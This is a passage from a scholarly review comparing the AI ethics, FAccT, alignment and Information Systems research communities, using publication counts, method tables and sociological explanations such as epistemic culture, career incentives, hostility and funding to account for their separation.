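| FAccT and alignment | Partly measured | Mentions and co-authors, but FAccT is merged with other ethics research and alignment with other safety research |
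| AI ethics and alignment | Partly measured | The same studies, which leave out philosophy journals |
| Information Systems and AI ethics | Partly measured | Seven of the twelve works found by Mirbabaie and colleagues, and the broad database categories used by Bartsch and colleagues |
| Information Systems and FAccT | Partly measured, in one direction | 47 FAccT papers in the review by Dolata and colleagues, none among the twelve works, and no count of what FAccT papers cite from Information Systems |
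| FAccT and AI ethics | Unmeasured | Individual examples and one survey respondent's complaint |
| Information Systems and alignment | Unmeasured | No count in either direction |

Information Systems and alignment research are probably the most distant pair. This is a guess based on the absence of alignment papers from the twelve works and from the references of Benbya and colleagues, neither of which came from a search for such papers. There is even less evidence on whether alignment papers cite Information Systems research, because citation databases include so little alignment writing.

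A first figure would take little work. Bartsch and colleagues have put their list of publications online, so someone could pick out the papers from actual Information Systems journals and search their references for alignment research. To check the other direction, they could search Kirchner and colleagues' collection of alignment writing for links to the eleven premier Information Systems journals.

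## What each community publishes, where, and on what evidence

Most AI safety papers and most AI ethics papers appear at the same conferences, but they cover different subjects and use different evidence. In the fullest comparison, *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers published at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue from the results that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. Some of their counts depend on definitions that favor this conclusion, but others hold up under quite different definitions.

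### How the models sorted the papers

Seven of the ten conferences are general, four for machine learning and three for language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms. One model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A closely related model then rechecked the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety classes and removed those where the concern was only a minor point, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

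Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. They define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because leading AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. A paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. Research on how models represent information counts as safety, even if it studies only a toy model.

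Researchers disagree about which papers count as AI safety research. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers to ones that Roytburg and Miller had classified for their co-authorship study. They agreed with that classification for 81 percent of the ethics papers but only 27 percent of the safety papers. They put 31 percent of the safety papers under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning, where words such as "safe" often had a different meaning. If they are right, about a third of the matched "safety" papers had little to do with AI safety.

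Silva and Oduro also had a model from a different company classify samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.89), but agreed less about which concerns were only side notes (a kappa of 0.46). One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 73 percent of them, but in only 12 of the 30 about whether to keep a paper. In the other 18, the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped. These checks suggest that the models applied the definitions fairly consistently, but both used the same definitions, so their agreement can't show that the definitions are good.

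### Safety papers have multiplied since 2023

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar classification of 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The table compares the post's counts of safety papers with those of Silva and Oduro. The percentages are shares of all accepted papers.

| Year | Ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Three conferences (LessWrong) |
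|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

The two results match, but both teams used nearly the same four classes and models from the DeepSeek family. The match is good evidence that the growth is real under this definition, but not that another definition would give the same result.

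A broader definition gives much larger numbers and slower growth. The *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024. That is 21 percent of its total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The yearly number of American articles grew by 66 percent over those years.

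The number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. The number of safety papers passed the number of ethics papers in 2025, by 69. When that happened depends on how the two fields are defined, since Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over roughly the same years, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers.

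About 85 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection date from 2024 or 2025. An ethics researcher writing at the start of 2023 had only about 160 safety papers from these conferences to cite. Older ethics papers may therefore cite little safety research partly because little had appeared at these conferences, although preprints and forum posts were also available.

### Most ethics papers share conferences with safety papers

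The seven general conferences published 97.1 percent of the safety papers (about 2,120) and 65.8 percent of the ethics papers (about 2,780), so even these conferences published more ethics papers than safety papers over the six years. The three specialised conferences' share of the ethics papers fell from 40 percent in 2020–2022 to 32 percent in 2023–2025.

Most ethics authors in this collection published at conferences that also publish nearly all the safety papers, so separate conferences can't be the whole reason the two fields seldom discuss each other's work.

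Most of the ethics papers appeared at general conferences, even with privacy papers excluded. The whole collection has 976 papers on privacy and surveillance. If all of them had appeared at general conferences, about 56 percent of the remaining ethics papers would still be from those conferences. Excluding them matters because almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, are about privacy, and many privacy researchers may have little reason to discuss alignment.

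The objection is stronger for research on governance, public participation and accountability. Silva and Oduro found that FAccT and AIES publish a lot of this work, while machine-learning conferences rarely do. Separate conferences may well isolate these researchers from alignment researchers, even if they don't isolate people who design fairness algorithms.

Researchers who attend the same conference may also have very little contact. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers to its main track in 2025, far more than anyone could read. The AAAI conference in January 2026 had separate special tracks on AI alignment (listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *40th AAAI 2026*, 2026) and AI for social impact (listed in the proceedings, AAAI, 2026), so researchers in the two areas could attend different sessions.

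Safety papers make up 3.7 percent of papers at the three ethics conferences and 3.1 percent at the general conferences, so safety researchers are not avoiding the ethics conferences in particular. Silva and Oduro describe safety research as barely present at the ethics conferences, which published only 63 safety papers, but that count is low because the conferences are small.

### Few safety papers study catastrophic risks directly

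Three topics account for 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422), and training models to behave as intended (398). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about the dangers most prominent in public debate. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 about keeping control of an untrustworthy model, and 1 about biological risk.

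The LessWrong classification has 101 papers on the same four topics, only 4.3 percent of its safety papers. It includes 2026, when some of these topics were probably more popular, but the two teams may also have defined the categories differently.

These figures don't show that alignment researchers neglect catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception could count only as interpretability. They also left out workshops, preprints and company reports. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves them out too, and says its results describe how safety is entering machine learning rather than the safety field as a whole. Still, an ethics researcher who learns about safety only from conference papers will see a lot of work on interpretability and very little on loss of control.

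In 2020, 56 percent of safety papers were about understanding models, through interpretability or monitoring. By 2025 that share had fallen to about a third, and most papers were about attacking models or restricting what they do. Theoretical work on the nature of agents fell from 18 percent to less than 1 percent, although the 18 percent was only six papers.

Ethics papers changed less. Fairness and discrimination account for 42 percent of them over the whole period, and privacy and surveillance for 23 percent. Philosophical and normative work makes up only 7 percent, partly because the collection excludes philosophy journals, so most of the ethics papers counted here are computer science papers.

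### Safety papers rarely use evidence from people

Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract. A paper could have more than one type.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
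| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Human studies are almost ten times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers, but most ethics papers don't include one, and more than two-thirds use automated metrics. Many researchers in both fields therefore test software on a standard dataset and report a score. Analysis of a model's internals is nearly unique to safety papers, and an ethics researcher without the same technical training might find it hard to evaluate.

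The 1.1 percent figure may understate how much safety research involves people. The coding scheme treats human evaluation, such as asking people to rate a model's answers, as separate from studies of participants. A paper can also describe its human evaluators in the main text without mentioning them in the abstract.

Part of the difference may come from the conferences. General machine-learning conferences publish many benchmark results, and nearly all the safety papers appear there. The table combines all ten conferences, so its roughly 440 ethics papers with human studies could in principle all have come from the three specialised ones, which published more than 1,400 ethics papers. A comparison of safety and ethics papers within NeurIPS might therefore show a much smaller gap.

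Research on AI systems in actual use is scarce in other collections too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. A search of titles and abstracts found high-risk subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, in 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers. These are shares of all generative AI papers, many of which have nothing to do with safety, and a paper about medicine may not use data from a hospital.

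Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify testing and evaluation papers, and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with systems after release. They blame this partly on companies, which hold the records of how people use their products and rarely share them. This lack of access would help explain why even ethics papers seldom draw on deployed systems.

Information Systems is missing from the table because Silva and Oduro included none of its conferences or journals. Human studies and deployed systems are probably more common in its papers than in either column, because the discipline has a tradition of interviews and case studies. If so, Information Systems has much of the evidence that safety research lacks. For example, a safety team that wants to know whether people really supervise an AI system could learn from a study of recruiters who routinely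 accept a hiring tool's recommendations.

### Harm to people, and what the coding leaves out

The gap is even larger for harm to people or social groups, which 11.3 percent of safety abstracts and 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts mention. The safety figure barely changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, while the number of papers rose sharply.

The definition explains part of the gap. Under the coding rules, mentioning catastrophic risk or "harmful content" did not count as mentioning harm to people, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would not qualify. Alignment researchers could reasonably object that extinction is an extreme harm to people. But counting those abstracts would not close the whole gap, because 37 percent of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

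The rule that classifies most papers on social bias as ethics also widens the gap, but it can't account for most of it. The ethics class has 690 papers on stereotypes, social bias and similar harms. If all of them counted as safety papers instead, and every one mentioned harm to people, the share of safety papers that mention such harm would rise to about 33 percent, and the ethics share would fall to about 73 percent. The gap would shrink from 66 points to 41.

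Within safety, only 2 percent of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 17 percent of papers on alignment training and 22 percent on red-teaming. Leaving out interpretability would raise the safety share to about 16 percent. Red-teaming papers may therefore be a better place than interpretability papers to look for links with ethics research, but these figures don't show whether red-teaming researchers discuss ethics researchers' views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to capture that kind of discussion with their modes of engagement.

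### The argument about anti-Blackness

Silva and Oduro build on the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all humanity. They apply this to AI and argue that the definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. They set out three expectations about the papers and said what results would contradict them.

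Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focus substantially on race, 55 percent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of all papers. Three of the 254 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly determine how research on race is labelled. They try to avoid this problem with measures they consider independent of the labels, including how often safety papers mention race. But that count depends on the labels, because a paper on racial bias in a language model will usually count as ethics. The measure of language has a similar weakness, because "bias" and "fairness" are typical ethics words and a paper on racial bias is therefore unlikely to count as using safety language. The concentration of race research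 at ethics conferences is the best of the three measures, because a paper's conference doesn't depend on how a model describes the paper.

Even that pattern could also appear if safety and ethics researchers had divided the subjects between them, without any view about whose lives matter. But some ethics papers have found that safety training and filters themselves harm speakers of African American English, and the division is harder to defend in those cases. Ethics research also gives Black communities little attention. Only 77 ethics papers, or 1.8 percent, name them. This is probably an undercount, because the models missed some indirect references, but it is unlikely to be a large one.

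### Who writes these papers

A paper's subject doesn't reliably show which community its authors belong to. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched about 2,300 safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had such a link. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and an independent academic can belong to the alignment community without a grant from it. But most of the growth in safety papers seems to come from machine-learning researchers outside the established safety organisations.

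Computer scientists also increasingly dominate research on AI's social effects. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, studied 101,919 AI preprints from 2014 to 2024. They counted a team as computer-science-only if every author had published at least 90 percent of their earlier work in computer science or engineering. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to find sentences about ethical values or social issues in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

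Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, devoted 20.9 percent of their sentences to these subjects, compared with 7.8 percent for computer-science-only teams. When Markus and colleagues controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length, the difference fell from 13 percentage points to less than 6.

Computer-science-only teams wrote 49.0 percent of all sentences with societal content in 2014 and 71.2 percent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. Computer-science-only teams wrote about three-quarters of all the papers throughout, so by 2024 their share of the societal content nearly matched their share of the papers. (At one point the paper gives the three-quarters figure for interdisciplinary teams, but its own graph caption contradicts that.)

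"Societal" is very broad here. It includes medical applications, and a sentence counts even if it only mentions political tweets as data. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because Markus and colleagues report that 26 percent of all sentences were societal, which is higher than the average for any type of team. The change over time is more useful, but it describes AI preprints in general. Like the conference collections, the preprint data excludes Information Systems journals, so the trend doesn't show that social scientists have stopped studying AI, since they may be publishing elsewhere.

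The two sets of findings make the conference figures harder to interpret. A fairness paper at NeurIPS may come from a team with no social scientist and no connection to FAccT, and a safety paper there may come from a team with no connection to any alignment organisation. If neither paper cites the other, the reason may be the habits of machine-learning researchers more than hostility between the FAccT and alignment communities.

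## What explains the separation

Sociologists of science have suggested many reasons why one group of researchers ignores another, and six could plausibly apply here. The communities may study different subjects, accept different evidence, have their work judged by different people, dislike each other, depend on different funders, or be growing too fast to keep up with outside work. More than one explanation is probably true. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different things, including fields that ignore each other even though they have no quarrel.

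### Different subjects

The simplest explanation is that the communities have little to learn from each other. This fits Merton's view that researchers cite work to acknowledge intellectual debts. If it is right, communities should cite each other more when their subjects overlap more, and low citation need not mean that anyone is narrow-minded.

Much of the citation record is consistent with researchers citing work they can use. Language-processing and computer-vision papers cite each other about a tenth as often as the sizes of the two fields predict, and this seems to need no special explanation. Vision papers cite machine-learning papers slightly more than expected, presumably because they regularly use machine-learning methods. A researcher studying how a model stores information has no comparable use for an audit of rejected job applicants.

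But researchers partly choose where their subject ends. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would include an audit of a hiring tool for sex discrimination. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition. Different subjects may therefore explain why two particular papers don't cite each other, but not why people who all worry about harm from AI divided the work this way.

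The two sides also don't clearly disagree about which harms are serious. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, with technical, sociotechnical, governance and philosophical backgrounds. The survey asked about four risks, including biased decisions, loss of human skills and human extinction. Researchers from different backgrounds gave similar ratings of how severe the risks were, although those in governance thought them more imminent. Most respondents came through a conference that aims to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably agree with one another more than safety and ethics researchers in general do.

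### Different evidence

In the 1990s Karin Knorr Cetina compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology, and introduced the term "epistemic culture" for a community's shared ways of producing knowledge. The physicists worked in huge teams and spent much of their effort understanding the errors of their own detector. The biologists worked at the bench in small groups, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it and try again. Both were doing good science, but someone trained in one laboratory would have struggled to judge work from the other.

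If different epistemic cultures explain the separation, we would expect researchers to ignore each other's work even when they study the same thing, and most of all when they can't assess the other side's methods.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied Knorr Cetina's idea to AI safety in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024). According to a summary from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, they examined four ways the community produces and spreads knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe how a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and then read forum posts to learn how to make models safer. At each step the student meets people who share the same assumptions. A researcher used to audits and interviews might not know what to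 make of a forecast or a prize-winning essay.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that the AI safety community's proposals had settled on a few technical solutions and did not engage with work outside its boundaries. Their study is good evidence of how people enter AI safety and come to share its standards, but weaker evidence that the field is unusually closed, because they deliberately excluded parallel communities. FAccT also has its own conference, favourite texts and ways of bringing in students, and nobody has studied both communities with the same questions.

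The study also comes from critics of the field. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, discussed it in a podcast by Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Burrell said there that contributors helped review each other's papers. A reviewer from an alignment laboratory might have asked harder questions, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

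Alignment researchers have a respectable reason to want different evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it misbehave, and care about the worst case. A system that passes 99.9 percent of its tests may still be unacceptable if the remaining 0.1 percent could be catastrophic. For alignment researchers, an audit that compares average rejection rates for men and women does not provide that evidence. A fairness researcher, in turn, may see one alarming conversation with a chatbot as an anecdote.

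Alignment papers may not meet this ideal, though. Navaie checked ten of them in a pilot study and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A sample this small, coded by one person, is weak evidence, and Navaie has registered a larger study. If the result holds up, the evidence in alignment papers is more like that in ordinary machine-learning papers, and so in the more technical half of FAccT, than the theory suggests.

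Bo and colleagues measured the difference in standards more directly. They asked respondents how useful various methods would be for studying each risk, such as testing a safeguard on users or building an automated benchmark. Using a statistical model, they estimated that for serious present risks, sociotechnical researchers preferred methods that involve people by 0.74 points and technical researchers by 0.42. For serious future risks, the estimates fell to 0.41 and 0.09. Technical researchers therefore value evidence from people, but hardly prefer it when the harm hasn't happened yet, which is understandable because there are no victims to interview.

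In the interviews, one technical researcher said that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and a sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues dismiss a careful study of ten people because the sample is small. Technical researchers also reported collaborating across disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

People learn these standards early. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students trained in computer science, analyse their own experiences in AI research. One introductory assignment required them to remove statistically unusual patients from medical records before predicting insurance risk. They noticed that they belonged to some of the groups they were removing. The assignment included a discussion question about the people represented in the dropped data, but they had to continue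 with the "cleaned" data, and software graded the result. They learned that a researcher can mention this kind of problem and then leave it out of the work. Three people's memories can't show how common such teaching is, but the lesson resembles the passing mentions of ethics in safety papers.

Interviews with fairness researchers suggest that standards of evidence are only part of the problem. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of them connected with an EU-funded interdisciplinary project. The paper borrows the idea of a "doable" problem from Joan Fujimura's study of cancer research. A problem is doable when the experiment is feasible and both the laboratory and the wider world support it. For example, a doctoral student who wants to test an explanation tool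 on real users needs participants, a supervisor with time to help, and a research community that accepts user studies.

Most of the ten researchers had no objection to socially oriented work, and one professor sent students to do short ethnographic studies at partner organisations. But one researcher couldn't think of a project that had involved real end users. Another could have built several credit models, each predicting default over a different period, such as six months or a year, but the partner company couldn't afford them. Group leaders also had to keep their staff employed, so they shaped projects around the skills those people already had. A computer science group that wins a fairness grant will therefore probably do computer science with it.

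These are the researchers' own accounts, and some may say they ran out of time when the work was never a priority. Still, respondents in *Studying People to Study AI* also rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with human participants, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Uncertainty about methods scored 1.6. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant.

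### Careers and reputation

The sociologist Richard Whitley thought of the sciences as organisations in which people work for reputation. He argued that a field's organisation depends on factors such as whether its members share model problems and solutions (Foss, 2007, *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?*). He also separated the intellectual organisation of the sciences from their social organisation, and *Social organization of knowledge* stresses that the two need not coincide. For example, harm from a hiring tool could be a single intellectual problem even though four different sets of editors and hiring committees reward work on it.

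On this view researchers cite the people who will judge them, and the same person should cite different work when writing for different judges.

The eleven premier journals in Information Systems carry special weight in tenure decisions, so a young professor in the field gains little by impressing FAccT reviewers. These journals also require a contribution to theory. A paper showing that a hiring tool rejects too many women must also use the case to improve a general account of, say, how managers come to rely on software. Citing organisation theory helps with that, but citing another audit of a hiring tool probably doesn't.

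Machine-learning researchers work to conference deadlines. The large conferences fall at different times of year, so a team whose paper is rejected by one can revise it and submit it to another within months. That leaves little time to learn an unfamiliar literature. NeurIPS also limits the main text to about nine pages, not counting the reference list. Citing work from another field therefore takes almost no space, but discussing its arguments leaves less room for results. This may partly explain why so many safety papers mention ethics without discussing it.

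Many alignment researchers bypass these judges. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads a safety organisation, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The article also lists the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The Alignment Forum has its own judges. New members have to earn the trust of existing ones, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Someone who wants to join therefore has much more reason to read and cite LessWrong posts than to read *MIS Quarterly*.

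The same article describes a split that is hard to explain by politics. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research don't engage with the established conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Both groups study language models using technical experiments, so if the complaint is fair, differences in subject or evidence can't explain why the newcomers miss this work. They may be reading what their own mentors and funders read.

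The survey by Bo and colleagues seems to count against the career explanation. Respondents rated career damage as one of the smallest barriers to research with human participants, at 0.93 out of 4, and rated difficulty in publishing at 1.0. But incentives can influence what researchers study even if no one feels them as a barrier. People who enjoy building benchmarks choose fields that reward benchmarks, and those who preferred other work may have left. Some interviewees did feel the pressure. One doctoral student planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to a technical adviser. Another, who works on theory, feared that colleagues would dismiss her studies of people as women's work.

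### A split without a feud

Information Systems has already gone through a similar separation from human-computer interaction, the field that designs and studies how people use computers. The two fields have had separate flagship conferences since the early 1980s. Gießmann, Jetter and colleagues say in *Clicking Past Each Other* (2026) that their study began when researchers from both fields, who had worked side by side in the same institute at the University of Lübeck for years, were planning travel to different conferences.

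Researchers used a language model to extract information from 989 papers in the human-computer interaction tracks of Information Systems conferences and 1,433 papers from CHI, the main conference in the field of human-computer interaction.

| | Information Systems tracks | CHI |
|---|---|---|
| Human–AI interaction as a topic | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Focus on individuals | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| Surveys | 79.6% | 87.4% |
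| Interviews | 12.7% | 45.6% |
| Structural equation modelling | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| Technology acceptance model | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Median number of participants | 150 | 31 |
| Papers that mention external funding | 19.7% | 66% |

Human–AI interaction was the most common topic in both collections, and nearly all the papers in each were about individuals. The large differences are in method. Information Systems researchers more often test a general theory on a large sample. They most often use the technology acceptance model, which explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people find a technology. They also often use structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing many relationships at once. CHI researchers more often interview a few people and describe their circumstances.

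The two sets of papers overlap in subject partly because Gießmann and colleagues kept only the CHI papers that matched keywords from Information Systems journals. Some of the differences in topic come from age, since the Information Systems papers go back to 2003 and the CHI papers only to 2016. But keywords and dates are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in median sample size.

These two fields have stayed apart without a public feud. Senior people in both say they share the same intellectual ground, and organisers held meetings to connect them in 2005 and 2018. Earlier attempts lasted no more than a few years. Gießmann and colleagues cite a finding that human-computer interaction papers mostly cite their own field, but they did not count references between the two fields. Since fields this close can separate quietly, Information Systems and alignment research could also have grown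 apart without an open dispute.

A German ranking gives CHI the same top grade as the main Information Systems conference, so a German researcher could gain from publishing at either. The split has persisted in Germany anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the career explanation. This may be because a ranking changes the reward for an accepted paper but not what reviewers want to see. An Information Systems researcher who submits a theory test to CHI still has to convince reviewers who would have preferred interviews.

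Information Systems has a tradition of interviews and case studies, but only about one in eight of its papers in the table used interviews. A FAccT researcher looking there for detailed accounts of working life would mostly find questionnaire studies.

Outsiders may miss this work simply because the Information Systems association's online library doesn't index references properly. Gießmann and colleagues found it difficult to compare the two fields' citations for this reason. Researchers who find papers by following citation links will also overlook many Information Systems conference papers. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the separation, but it would be one of the easiest causes to fix.

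### Boundary work and hostility

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for how scientists distinguish their field from its rivals. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical when comparing it with religion, and as pure and theoretical when comparing it with engineering.

Researchers often use two arguments to separate AI ethics from AI safety. Ethics researchers say that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm, while safety and machine-learning researchers say that ethics work is too vague to implement.

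Critics who make the distraction argument say that money, political attention and talent are limited, and that companies look responsible by worrying about a future catastrophe while their current products hurt people. In the conversation with Hendrix, Metcalf said that nonprofits with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how many other views might be heard without that spending. Transformer makes the related point that AI companies warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then argue that they must build them before someone worse does.

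The best reply to the argument that these communities compete for attention and money is that neither is a fixed amount. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Many donors support alignment research because they fear extinction, and they might otherwise have funded work on another existential risk rather than fairness research. The reply is weaker on politics, because a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and neither the experiments nor the donors' motives are evidence of who gets invited to them.

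The vagueness argument starts from the complaint that engineers can't work out what to build from words such as "fairness" and "accountability". This is a fair criticism of many sets of AI principles, which rarely include guidance on what to do when two principles conflict. In the study by Fahimi and colleagues, one fairness researcher also remarked that everyone understands fairness differently, and most of the ten researchers hoped that regulation would give them clearer standards.

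Ethics researchers can answer that FAccT papers contain plenty of precise definitions of fairness, but choosing between them is hard, and more mathematics won't settle who should be harmed by errors. They can also point out that alignment research has its own problem with definitions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Andrew Smart and colleagues read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values, after excluding those that used the phrase only in passing. Most of the 94 never defined what a value is, and the papers relied heavily on people's preferences instead.

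An alignment researcher might respond that a model can learn from a set of preferences with or without a definition. That is an advantage, but it shifts the vagueness to the decisions about whose preferences to collect and what to ask. A technical researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that the hard part is defining a bad output, and that in their own work they assumed someone had already done it. So vagueness doesn't justify ignoring ethics research in particular.

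Indifference fits the lack of citations between the fields better than hostility does. If hostility were the main cause, many papers should confront the other field, but only 1.5 percent of ethics papers and even fewer safety papers do. Open hostility might even increase citations, because authors usually cite the people they attack.

Some of the hostility may not show up in published papers, though. Metcalf and Burrell collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published, and asked for the earlier reviews. Many reviewers had said the papers were too negative about the community or generalised too much about people. Some of those papers may have deserved rejection for other reasons. But if reviewers routinely discourage this kind of criticism, counts of published papers will understate the conflict. Dismissal also runs in more than one direction. Krueger told Transformer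 that most academics wrote off alignment as very fringe until quite recently, and a technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that safety researchers are probably prejudiced against traditional academia.

The public argument involves more than two camps. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from the broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes many competing voices and ideologies.

Hostility cannot explain the neglect of Information Systems. There is no public quarrel with its researchers, and nobody accuses them of distracting the public from real harm. Yet almost every study and appeal that tries to connect research on AI harms leaves them out. An explanation that covers all four communities therefore cannot depend on hostility.

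### Money and employers

Merton thought scientists should be disinterested, meaning their findings should not depend on who benefits. Later historians showed how funding can bias research even when no one fakes a result. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, for example, found that tobacco companies paid for honest work on other causes of cancer, such as heredity, and then used it to cast doubt on the link with smoking. If funding explains the separation, we would expect researchers to cite others with the same funder and avoid work that would annoy that funder.

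Philanthropy pays for much of AI safety. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of similar donors supports training programmes, nonprofit laboratories and individual researchers, and Transformer describes funders and researchers who live, work and socialise together in a few cities. This money lets people do alignment research without a university post, so they don't have to satisfy a tenure committee or a journal editor.

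Accepting philanthropic money doesn't necessarily bring a researcher into the safety community. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project on AI safety's epistemic culture began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field with money from his cryptocurrency business, FTX. Some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to get out of a term's teaching and thought of them as ordinary grants. Philanthropy also can't account for most safety papers, because the LessWrong count found links to known safety organisations, programmes or funders in only about a quarter of them.

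Technology companies sponsor FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) write in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that these companies also pay the salaries of many of its organisers. Their main example is an audit of software for screening job applicants. The company that makes it, Pymetrics, let researchers at Northeastern University examine the software, paid for the audit and agreed with them on a limited set of questions. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The arrangement gave the auditors access to code that outsiders normally never see, but it also let the company help choose what they looked for.

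Young and colleagues argue that sponsorship pushes FAccT towards technical fixes and away from the testimony of people whom AI systems have harmed. If so, sponsorship should bring FAccT closer to machine learning. Several companies with an interest in FAccT also employ alignment researchers, so company money gives FAccT and alignment researchers no obvious reason to ignore each other. It better explains what both communities leave out, such as harsh criticism of those companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, legal and communications staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review.

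Nobody seems to have compared the reference lists of safety papers by funder, although the acknowledgements in most papers would make that possible. Grant-makers probably have less influence over whom people cite in Information Systems, where far fewer papers mention outside funding.

### Speed and size

In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed that papers in active sciences cite mostly recent work, which he called the research front. Growth strengthens the effect. If a field's total number of papers doubles every year, half of them are less than a year old. Researchers in such a field can fill their reading time with new papers from people they already know.

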